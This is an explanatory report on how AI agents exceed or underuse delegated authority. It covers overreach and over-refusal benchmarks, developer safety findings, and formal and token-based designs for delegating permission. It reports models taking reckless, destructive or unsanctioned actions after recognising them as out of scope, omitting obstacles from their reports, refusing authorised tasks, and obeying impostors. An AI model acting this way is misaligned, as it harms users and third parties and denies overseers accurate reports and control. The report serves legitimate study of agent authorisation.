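An agent that never acts will never exceed its authorisation, so tests also need to measure whether agents complete the tasks they are authorised to do. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) measured both with matched tasks. Some looked risky but were authorised, and others looked routine but required a forbidden action. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorised ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.9% and 40.4% on the same two measures. A version of Qwen3.8-27B with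 its refusals removed completed 90.2% of the authorised tasks but avoided unsafe actions in only 66.4% of the forbidden ones.

The high safety scores are compatible with the AuthorizationBench results. Yang and colleagues' forbidden tasks test whether an agent refuses or contains disguised harmful requests, while AuthorizationBench tests whether it completes a legitimate request without taking an extra step. A model may be very good at spotting harmful requests and still post to a forum without permission.

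In DelegationBench, where most actions are mundane, models usually erred more by acting too freely than by being too cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the cases where the majority of three human annotators thought it should hold back, and held back in 19.4% of the cases where the majority thought it should act. Claude Sonnet 5's figures were 36.5% and 20.0%. The two benchmarks suggest that models respond too much to how alarming an action looks and too little to whether the user authorised it.

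If so, making agents more cautious in general would be a poor remedy. Yang and colleagues had better results with a small add-on model that revises the agent's reasoning before each action, using what the agent has learned during the task. Across ten configurations, it raised completion of authorised tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 percentage points and improved safety on forbidden tasks by 5.4 points.

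### Developers' tests of newer models

Several system cards, the safety reports that developers publish on new models, now cover overreach. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on obeying restrictions. Each developer uses its own tasks and definitions, so the figures can show a trend within one company but aren't comparable with AuthorizationBench's 19.2%.

Anthropic's models improved quickly on one such test, which checks for destructive actions in production systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. In its later card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that reckless actions and excessive refusals had fallen substantially since Opus 4.7, further evidence that a developer can reduce both errors at once.

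Later cards are less encouraging. Anthropic found in June that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the same model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs with internet access. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, which is a serious weakness in an agent that must tell real approvals from forged ones.

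OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model overreached. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to abandon a task early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company finds it hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

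The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Clearer instructions would do little to stop an agent that has already recognised the boundary. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have suspected that it was in a simulation.

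OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of agentic work, but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. That would make overreach harder to notice for users who rely on an agent's own account of its work.

### Who decides where the boundary was

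All these rates depend on how a person or program decides what counts as overreach. To check the AuthorizationBench judge, a person labelled 100 runs without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on 97. In one disagreement, a user had asked an agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the user's agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The person considered this outside the instruction, while the judge treated it as helpful context. Errors at this rate wouldn't change the overall findings, but they could easily reorder models a point or two apart.

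Qu and colleagues' fixed rules seem too strict. They flagged 25 of 50 sampled runs, but human reviewers considered only 19 of those overeager. The reviewers could see the rules' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. *OverAct* (2026) avoids judgment calls by comparing the tools an agent uses with the minimum the request requires. It reports widespread over-authorisation among seven models in more than 90,000 runs. But under this standard, an extra lookup that the user might have welcomed also counts as over-authorisation.

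People also disagree about whether an agent has stayed within its instructions. One of Qu's two reviewers flagged 15 of 50 runs, and the other flagged 19 of the same 50. Pochampally's three annotators, all computer science students, were unanimous on only 79 of 156 scenarios.

The annotators' most surprising answers concerned actions that the user hadn't requested. In one pair of scenarios, the agent proposes to move a meeting. The user has asked for the move in the first version, but only for a report of calendar conflicts in the second. Across 12 such pairs, the models' willingness to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the request was narrower, while the annotators' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. In 8 of the 12 narrower versions, most annotators would still have let the agent go ahead. Three students can't represent users in general, but if many users are this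 permissive, some actions that AuthorizationBench counts as overreach wouldn't bother the person who gave the instruction, and an agent trained to the strict standard would ask more questions than that person wants.

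## Formal models of delegated authority

Unlike tests of agents, a formal model can establish that a system which follows certain rules will never permit a particular action, whatever an agent tries to do. The proof covers only the system in the model, so it doesn't show that a company has set up its software that way or given the right permissions to the right people. Much of the formal work on delegation goes back to a fault in a compiler in about 1977.

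### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the fault, which occurred at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, along with STAT, a file of statistics that the compiler collected about its own use, and BILL, a file of Tymshare's billing information.

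Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in the SYSX directory so that it could update the file STAT. Customers who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the debugging file. The operating system let the compiler open the file for writing because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

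The compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the licence. It should have used the customer's authority to write the debugging output and the licence's authority to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority it was using.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write any file in SYSX, but someone with proper access to that directory might want output there. It could refuse only BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and programmers would have to update the compiler whenever they added another. Tymshare instead created a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. This would have stopped the customer, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority did not involve files.

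Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the confused deputy to four conditions:

1. The user lacks permission for an action.
2. The deputy has that permission.
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. The deputy takes the action as a consequence of the request.

Ash, the OpenClaw agent that gave a stranger its owner's emails, meets all four conditions for a confused deputy. If Maya's agent deletes the production environment while repairing the billing service, it does not meet the first condition, because Maya is authorized to delete production herself. A company could therefore prevent every confused deputy and still permit that deletion.

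### Capabilities and the objections to them

Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that identifies an object and gives its holder permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the customer would supply one for the debugging file. A customer with no capability for BILL could not pass one to the compiler, and typing the file's name would not give the compiler access to it.

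Common tools for building agents still separate the permission to act from the name of the thing acted on. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none by default checks the values in each call against a policy. An agent with a refund tool may therefore get its permission from the developer and the recipient's account from an email it has just read, much as the compiler got its permission from Tymshare and the file name from a customer.

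One objection to capabilities concerns what happens after somebody hands them over. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, point out that if holders can transfer their permissions, the owner will struggle to contain them. If holders can't, the owner must prepare permissions in advance for every helper that the first delegate might need. Either way, the service never checks whether the holder is a suitable delegate. The PocketOS deletion shows the danger, since Railway's systems accepted a token that the agent had found in an unrelated file. (The token was not a capability in Hardy's sense, because it didn't identify the volume to delete.)

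Capabilities are also weaker over a long task than in a single call. Gallo and *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) both accept that capabilities solve Hardy's original problem, but a program that works through many steps may hold several unrelated permissions at once. Suppose Maya's agent also works for the infrastructure team, which has given it a capability to delete old environments, including production's. A capability does not by itself record which job it was for, so the agent could use this one during the billing repair. Gallo proposes linking each step to the request that caused it and checking the step only against the authority that came with that request. Gallo's paper assumes that nobody can forge these links and leaves their construction to other work.

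Capabilities also cannot control what an agent sends through a permitted route. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor which checks neither the content nor the quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that the agent may use and outsiders can observe. If Maya's agent may read the billing logs and post to a public status page, such a monitor can't tell a notice about the repair from a list of customers.

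### The "speaks for" calculus

Abadi and colleagues wanted a service to consider the identities of both the person who delegates and the delegate. They developed a logic of requests in which A and B can be people, programs or communication channels, and "A says s" means that A makes the request or statement s. Four further expressions do most of the work:

- A ⇒ B, or "A speaks for B". If A says s, then B says s.
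- B|A, or "B quoting A". B says that A says s, which may be false.
- B for A, or "B on behalf of A". B quotes A, and A has delegated to B.
- A ∧ B, or "A and B jointly". Both of them say s.

Speaking for somebody is the strongest of these relations. If the agent speaks for Maya, a service that acts on Maya's requests must act on the agent's too. An agent that impersonates Maya by using her login gets this power.

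Acting on her behalf is weaker, and both sides have to agree to it. In the version by Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1991), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Maya (M) first makes a statement about her agent (G):

M says (G|M ⇒ G for M)

The agent accepts by making the same statement while quoting her:

G|M says (G|M ⇒ G for M)

From then on, the agent acts for Maya only when it quotes her, so a request it makes in its own name doesn't use her authority by mistake. Lampson and colleagues suggest that the delegation last about 30 minutes, after which the agent must ask Maya to renew it.

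A service can now keep an access list for each action and enter Maya, the agent alone, and the agent acting for Maya separately.

| Action | Who may request it |
|---|---|
| Check whether the billing service is running | M; G; G for M |
| Edit the billing code | M; G for M |
| Delete the production environment | M |

The agent can check the service on its own initiative, but it can edit the code only on Maya's behalf. It can't delete production in either capacity. If it uses Maya's login, however, the service treats the request as hers and allows the deletion, so the permission list is useful only if the agent has its own identity.

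The company could replace the last entry with M ∧ P, where P is Priya, a second engineer. Neither engineer could then delete production alone. But an agent that holds both engineers' logins speaks for each of them, and can make the joint request without either knowing.

The calculus can also limit a delegation to one task. Abadi and colleagues let people adopt a role that reduces their power, partly to protect against mistakes. Maya could delegate in the role of billing repairer, and the agent's requests would come from "G for (M as billing repairer)". The company would add this entry, instead of the broader "G for M", to the list for editing billing code and to no other list.

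Deciding whether a request satisfies an access list can take exponential time in the general version of the calculus. Abadi and colleagues therefore restrict the form of the entries and give a simpler algorithm, which they prove correct for their main mathematical model. The proof doesn't determine which entries a company should write. Abadi and colleagues conclude that the meaning of delegation is a matter of policy or convention.

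### Three rules for effective permission

The simplest policies calculate what an agent may do from sets of permissions. For example, Maya's agent might use a service account that several teams share, while she grants the agent only the permissions the billing repair needs.

| Permission | Maya (U) | Agent's account (G) | Task (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the billing logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the billing code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
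| Run the billing tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release a version to customers | Yes | No | No |
| Delete the production environment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read customers' payment records | No | Yes | No |

The three rules give different results:

- **Agent alone (G):** the agent may do everything except release a version. It can delete production.
- **Union (U ∪ G):** the agent may do all six things. It can delete production.
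- **Intersection (U ∩ G ∩ T):** the agent may read the logs, edit the code and run the tests. It can't delete production.

This last result depends on the task, because the intersection of Maya's permissions and the agent's, U ∩ G, still includes deletion. The next table shows what happens to a deletion request when the agent's account or the user changes but the task still excludes deletion.

| Rule | Maya asks; the agent's account can delete | Maya asks; the agent's account cannot delete | A junior colleague asks; the agent's account can delete |
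|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Union | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| User and agent | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| User, agent and task | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The agent-alone rule suits work that has no user. Microsoft calls this app-only access and gives automation and backups as examples. It is a poor rule for an agent that takes requests from people with different permissions, because it allows confused deputies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who can't open the personnel database but gets everyone's salary by asking an agent that can.

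A company is unlikely to deliberately choose the union of the user's and the agent's permissions, but it can easily end up with it. An agent may hold both a user's login and its own account, and each service accepts whichever one permits the action. Gallo calls this "authority mixing" and proves that it makes the confused deputy problem possible.

Commercial software already commonly limits an agent to the intersection of its own permissions and the user's. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes an application with permission to update every profile in an organisation. A user still can't change a colleague's profile through it unless they have that right themselves. This protects the company from the junior colleague in the table, but it protects Maya only if somebody also limits the application to her task.

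Intersecting permissions can also be too strict. Hardy's compiler needed to write statistics to STAT, a file that Tymshare had to protect from its customers. Requiring the customer's permission for everything the compiler did would have protected the billing file but also stopped the compiler from recording statistics. Abadi and colleagues give a similar example, in which a file server lets a trusted machine read a program that the machine's user may run but not read. An agent may also need to write to a log that Maya must not edit. The company should treat that write as a separate request under the agent's own authority, and apply the intersection to what the agent does for Maya.

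### Attenuation

Agents often pass part of a task to other agents, which would undo these limits if each one could add permissions of its own. Attenuation prevents this by requiring that every further delegation keep or narrow the authority it came from. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it for a chain in which K₀ is the user's set of permissions and Kᵢ is the set at step i:

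Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ

The last agent in a delegation chain may use only the permissions that appear at every step, K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ. Expiry times follow the same rule, so no agent can extend a grant by passing it on.

Suppose Maya's agent may read the logs, edit the code and run the tests until six o'clock. It gives a second agent permission to run the tests until three, and nothing else. The second agent can let a third agent run the tests until two, but it can't let the third agent edit the code or run the tests until four. An attacker who takes over the third agent can use this grant only to run the tests until two.

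The subset rule also allows the first agent to pass on all its permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sets a stricter standard, allowing an agent to hand over only the resources the smaller task requires. A service can easily check that one list of permissions contains another, but to check that the second agent needs access only to the tests, it would have to determine what the task requires.

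Attenuation also depends on translating permissions accurately between systems. Gallo points out that services describe permissions in different terms, so an overly broad translation can widen an agent's access without breaking the formal rule. For example, "edit the billing code" might become permission to write to a repository that also holds the code for customer logins.

### What permission leaves open

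Even a correct intersection checks one action at a time. An agent might be allowed to read an internal document and to send email, while company policy forbids it to email an outside recipient after reading the document. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and concludes that limiting the combined effect of an agent's actions is among the main unsolved problems.

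The harder problem for Maya is that having permission to delete production doesn't mean she asked for it, and only the task set T records what she asked for. Gallo's model assumes that the user selects some of her permissions for each request, and a theorem guarantees that no later step can exceed them. Maya's request mentions a fault in the billing service but doesn't specify which permissions to use. If the software responds by granting the agent all of her permissions, the theorem still holds, but the agent can delete production.

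Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, an agent has actual authority for an action if, when taking it, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants it done. Maya's request implies authority to read the logs, though she never mentioned them. If she has let the agent restart the service on previous mornings, it may reasonably believe that it can do so again. Nothing she has said or done suggests that she wants production deleted, so the agent has no actual authority to delete it, even if no system would block it. Lawyers developed this test for human agents, and it is used here to judge what software does, not to state the law on AI.

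The test also explains why the source of an instruction matters. Zhou and Zhang argue that an agent may base its decisions on facts in a document it retrieves, but may not treat the document as approval for an action. Actual authority can also end while the permissions remain. When Summer Yue ordered her OpenClaw agent to stop, it no longer had authority to delete her email but still had the access to do so.

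No access control system can apply this test directly, because a service receives a token and a command, not the conversation that would show what the agent could reasonably believe. Even people with a full description often disagree, as the DelegationBench annotators did.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose terms that software can check. They borrow from contract law, in which one party delegates a duty to another, and treat each delegation to an agent as a contract with conditions. These conditions can limit the resources, the time, the network the agent works from, and how many times agents may pass the task on.

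In their example, Bob is allowed to view a folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent's session is assigned to the engineering department, and the folder belongs to that department. The agent can view the folder because somebody with access has delegated to it and its session covers the folder. It loses access when the hour ends or the session leaves the department. The system checks current permissions at each request, so the agent would also lose access if Bob did. The five-plane design instead records what the user could do at the time of delegation. If Maya changed jobs at noon, her agent could keep its access until six unless somebody revoked it.

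Ibrahim and Li consider it more practical to limit the resources an agent can access than to list every action it might take. This is a weakness in Maya's case because the agent needs access to the production environment to repair it, and she doesn't want that environment deleted. In their core model, her delegation doesn't list individual actions. If the company lets agents inherit both editing and deletion rights over production, and the agent's session covers production, the agent can delete it. The company could prevent this by never letting agents inherit deletion rights or by adding a condition to the contract, but someone would have to foresee the risk. If the contract has no term about restarting the billing service at ten in the morning, the software must either apply a default or ask Maya.

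## Binding an agent's identity to its user in tokens and credentials

A service can apply separate rules to Maya and her agent only if it can tell that both are involved in a request. OAuth token exchange, the standard in which Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation from impersonation, lets an agent get a token that names both. The authorisation server, which issues and signs the company's tokens, creates this token from two others.

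### Exchanging tokens for the billing repair

When Maya starts the repair, she logs in and her agent receives a token that identifies her. The agent also holds a token that identifies the agent itself. The exchange then has four steps:

1. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server, marking Maya's as the subject token and its own as the actor token. It also names the service it wants to use and the permissions it wants there.
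2. The server checks that both tokens are genuine and current, and that this agent may act for Maya. Her token can include a field, `may_act`, that names a permitted agent. Otherwise the standard leaves this decision to the company's policy.
3. The server decides how much of the request to grant and returns a new, signed token.
4. The agent presents the new token to the billing code repository, which checks the signature and the contents before it accepts an edit.

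The new token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "repair-agent" },
  "aud": "billing-repository",
  "scope": "code:edit",
  "exp": 1796407200
}
```

The subject field, `sub`, identifies the person the agent acts for, and the actor field, `act`, identifies the agent. The remaining fields give the issuing server, the service that should accept the token, the permission, and the expiry time (six o'clock, counted in seconds since the start of 1970). If anyone alters a field, the signature no longer matches.

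If the agent sends only Maya's token, the server may return one that names only her, which is impersonation again. The company also has to make sure its services reject the token from Maya's login. The agent has that token before the exchange, so if the repository accepts it, the agent can skip the exchange and act as Maya.

### Narrowing the token

A scope such as `code:edit` could cover every repository in the company. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), another internet standard, lets the agent ask for one action on one resource:

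```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "code_repository",
  "identifier": "billing-service",
  "actions": ["edit"]
}]
```

The standard defines the format but not what "code_repository" or "edit" means. The company has to define those terms and write software that enforces them. An authorisation server must refuse a type it doesn't recognise. Defining and enforcing these terms is more work than choosing a scope from a list, which may be why broad scopes persist.

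The `aud` field ties the token to one service. Suppose the agent also reads logs from an outside supplier, and someone at the supplier copies the token the agent presents. The repository would reject the copy because its `aud` field lists only the log service.

A thief could still use the copy at the log service unless the token is also tied to a key. Under a standard called DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), the agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the agent signs a short message containing the time, the address it is contacting and a unique number. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint, so somebody who has only the token can't use it.

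Key binding would have made the Railway token harder for the PocketOS agent to use, because the agent would have needed the private key as well as the token it found in a file. But an agent on a developer's computer can often read whatever the developer can. If the private key had also been stored in a readable file, the agent could have found it too.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

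Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic for connecting models to tools and data. The November 2025 version of its authorisation rules builds on OAuth. The agent's software must name the MCP server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other service. The server may not forward the agent's token to another service. To call a cloud provider, for example, it must obtain a separate token from that provider.

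These rules block one kind of confused deputy, in which a tool's server passes along a token that the next service should not accept, but authorisation under MCP is optional. Under the rules, tools that run on the user's computer should take their credentials from its settings, where an agent may find far more than the task needs. The rules also do not require separate subject and actor fields. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, rates MCP as a partial solution because it leaves identity out of scope by design.

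### A credential that the user signs

In a token exchange, the company's server signs the grant. This is enough for the company's own repository, but an outside service may want evidence that Maya herself made the grant. The user-signed token that South and colleagues propose could provide that evidence.

In their design, Maya first logs in to an OpenID provider, which confirms people's identities, and registers her agent there. She then signs a delegation token containing hashes of her identity token and the agent's. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. If someone attaches Maya's delegation token to another agent, the hashes no longer match. The token can also include a summary of the agent's goal and an address where the service can log what the agent does.

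The agent's identity token can describe the agent as well as name it. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a physician's credentials. The portal gives it access to every record, including a video assessment that the agent can't process. The agent then writes a diagnosis with a standard warning that it didn't use all the information, and the physician overlooks the warning. If the credential had listed the agent as text-only, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

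They also propose giving an assistant separate credentials for work and personal tasks, so that a service could refuse to let it use work documents to complete a personal form.

Maya's signature shows only that someone used her signing key. If that key is on the laptop where her agent runs, the agent may be able to sign its own grant.

South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, signed statements that a service can check without depending on one central provider. Maya could use one to prove that she is an authorised engineer without disclosing the rest of her profile. The drawback is that anyone using verifiable credentials at scale would have to rebuild the well-tested ways to revoke a token that OpenID systems already have.

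### Binding a grant to a face

Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026), in *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, replace the signing key with the user's face. Their system, BIND, first encrypts the agent's identity and the scope of its task, then encodes the result as a string of bits, A, with enough redundancy to repair some errors. A camera takes a fresh picture of the user, and software turns it into another string of bits, b′. The delegation token contains

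S = b′ ⊕ A

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. To open the token, an identity provider uses b, the bits from a picture it took when the user enrolled:

b ⊕ S = A ⊕ (b ⊕ b′)

The expression in brackets has a 1 wherever the two pictures disagree. Two pictures of the same person disagree in few places, so the error correction recovers A, but it fails when the pictures show different people because they disagree in too many. In the main version, the code can correct errors in up to about 14% of the bits.

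With its best settings, BIND recovered the token for 96% of matching pairs in one set of face photographs, so it would reject a legitimate user about once in 25 attempts. It recovered the token for none of the mismatched pairs in that set. However, the false-match rates reported for the set are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 mismatched pairs, and with that few the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. On two other sets, the same version recovered the token for 93.3% and 89.2% of matching pairs, and on one of them it also did so for 0.12% of mismatched pairs.

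A face is also not a secret, and the equations don't distinguish a live face from a good photograph, so the security depends on the camera and its software. Benjamin and colleagues leave a more rigorous security analysis to future work.

BIND also relies on the agent to work out which privileges the task requires and present them to the user. If the agent asks for too much and the user approves without reading the request, the agent could receive excessive privileges that are still securely bound to the user's face.

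### Binding a payment to its contents

The tokens described so far record what a user granted, but in a company that user may no longer have the authority to grant it. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a payment system from their company, ChainIT, that checks the organisation's records before each payment. The records state who may spend money, in what role, for what purpose, up to what limit and with whose agreement. A manager can give an agent a narrower version of their own authority, limited to certain payees and amounts, and the system checks at each payment whether the manager still has that authority.

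The same system ties a person's approval to the exact payment. Suppose an agent at Maya's company prepares a payment of €4,800 to the hosting provider, and a finance manager approves it. The system computes a hash from the payer, the payee, the destination account, the amount, the currency, the fees, a single-use number and the period in which the payment may be made. If an attacker changes the account number, the hash changes and the approval no longer matches the payment.

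Before the payment runs, the system reserves €4,800 of the agent's budget so that two simultaneous requests can't both pass the budget check and together exceed the budget. The agent then receives a single-use credential that works only for that payment and only with the key from the agent's current session.

The agent can pay within its limits without asking anyone. A new payee, a higher amount or a payment method that can't be reversed needs a person's approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as announced in September 2025, makes a similar distinction. It calls a signed record of consent a mandate. A cart mandate covers the exact items and price the user has seen, while an intent mandate sets conditions for purchases the agent may make while the user is away.

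ChainIT sells the system described in its white paper, which shows what such a system could check but not how well it works in practice. Even a perfect version would prove only who acted for whom and what a person approved, not that anyone wanted the result. If the hosting provider's invoice is a convincing forgery, the finance manager may approve the payment the forger intended. Maya's token has the same limit, since it would still be valid if the agent's edit charged every customer twice.

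### Testing the designs

The table shows how four of these designs handle some common failures. The token exchange column applies only to a token tied to one service and one key.

| Failure | Token exchange | User-signed credential | Face-bound token (BIND) | Payment credential (ChainIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the token | Useless without the agent's key | Depends on whether the service makes the presenter prove that it is the named agent | Recovers the right agent's name, but another check must confirm who presented it | Useless without the session key |
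| Someone reuses an old approval | The agent can use the token repeatedly until it expires | The agent can use it until it expires or the user revokes it | Blocked if the scope contains a one-time value | Blocked, because the credential works once |
| The agent passes work to a sub-agent | The new token can list earlier agents | The user must sign for each new agent | The user must provide a new face scan for each sub-agent created during the task | The agent's grant states whether it may pass on authority |
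| The user withdraws permission during the task | The token may work until it expires | Blocked if the service checks for revocation | Sessions already open follow ordinary token rules | Blocked if the system checks the current status |

Token exchange records a chain of agents by placing one actor field inside another. If Maya's repair agent hands the tests to a test agent, the new token contains:

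```json
"act": {
  "sub": "test-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "repair-agent" }
}
```

The test agent is the current actor. Jones and colleagues tell services to base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main fields, and to treat earlier agents as background information. The record of earlier agents is therefore more useful to an investigator than to the repository when it decides whether to accept an edit. Its accuracy also depends on the authorisation server reporting the chain correctly, since the earlier agents don't sign it. Otsuka and colleagues identify the lack of a widely deployed standard for verifying such chains as the central gap in accountability. Attenuation would limit what the test agent could do, but the nested fields don't enforce it.

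BIND avoids this gap by requiring the user to look into a camera whenever the plan changes. Benjamin and colleagues admit that this is inefficient and suggest limiting it to critical tasks. The other links in the chain would then have no biometric proof.

Withdrawing an agent's access is difficult because a token exchange happens once, and Jones and colleagues don't require the server to link the new token to the old ones. If Maya revokes her original token at noon, the agent's token may still work until six. The company could shorten this delay by issuing tokens that last five minutes, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. It could instead make the repository check with the authorisation server before every edit, but this is slower and stops all work when that server fails. ChainIT allows a recent stored status for low-risk payments and requires a live check for risky ones.

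### Agents that obey impostors

A false display name does not affect any of these credentials, because the service checks an identifier and a signature, not the name. The agent is easier to fool. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, an impostor changed a chat display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent detected the different account in the usual channel, but in a new private channel it accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its own stored files and hand over administrative access.

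Better tokens would not have prevented this. The agent was using its own legitimate permissions, so a service would have received a valid credential from the correct agent, acting for the correct owner. The error occurred earlier, when the agent treated a name as proof of who was speaking. The chat software already had a better identifier, the account number, and could have checked it in every channel before passing instructions to the agent.

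Email addresses cause a related problem. South and colleagues mention linking a grant to an email account as one option, and note that applications commonly identify people this way. But an organisation can reassign a former employee's address, and whoever controls a company's user directory may be able to enter an outsider's address. A service that identifies users by address alone could then open the wrong person's account, or accept an agent as acting for the wrong person. OpenID Connect, the login standard on which South and colleagues build, therefore specifies that services should recognise a user by a permanent identifier together with the name of the provider that issued it.

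*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that addresses suit agents even less well than they suit people. An address requires a central registrar and is meant for one lasting recipient, whereas an operator can copy an agent a thousand times and delete the copies within minutes. The paper instead derives each agent's identifier from a cryptographic key. Since a key doesn't show who is responsible for the agent, it adds a time-limited delegation from a person, a fingerprint of the agent's model and a record of the agent's behaviour. The fingerprint and the behaviour record are meant to reveal when an operator has secretly replaced the model.

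Another approach is to make the agent check who is giving it orders. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) store the owner's biometric data in the agent's configuration and have the agent check its operator against that data, so an impostor could not pass as the owner by using a false display name. They also record the link between user and agent on a blockchain, and have the agent produce a mathematical proof that it is running the registered program. The proof would expose an attacker who substituted different code, but not a planted instruction, because the correct program can read a malicious email and obey it. Otsuka and colleagues likewise note that using a credential to verify what an agent is doesn't guarantee what it will do.

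### Whether a service must admit an identified agent

An agent can find it harder to gain access if it identifies itself, although all these designs are based on the assumption that doing so will help. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can log in to users' Amazon accounts and place orders. According to SCC Online (2026), Perplexity chose not to send a signal that would have shown Amazon when a user had activated the assistant. Amazon had said that the signal would let it block the assistant.

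Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if customers had given theirs. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. An appeals court suspended the order during the appeal.

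On 4 August the appeals court overturned the order. It concluded that users, rather than Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon with the help of Perplexity's tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court as writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice". The court left its ruling in place in September.

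The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit agents. It also leaves open claims under contract and tort law (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). Amazon has since relied more on its contracts with customers. In September, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of the amended case but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

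*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon argues that a business should be able to decide whether to take part, as a restaurant can with a delivery app. It also says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods".

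*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that an authorised agent is only a means for a person to use rights they already have. On this view, a service should usually admit an authenticated agent, and should restrict it only to prevent a concrete harm and by the least restrictive means. Agents would have to disclose their purpose and the person they act for, and platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents. The duty on platforms matters because agents have a strong reason to hide if they must identify themselves to a platform that is free to block them.

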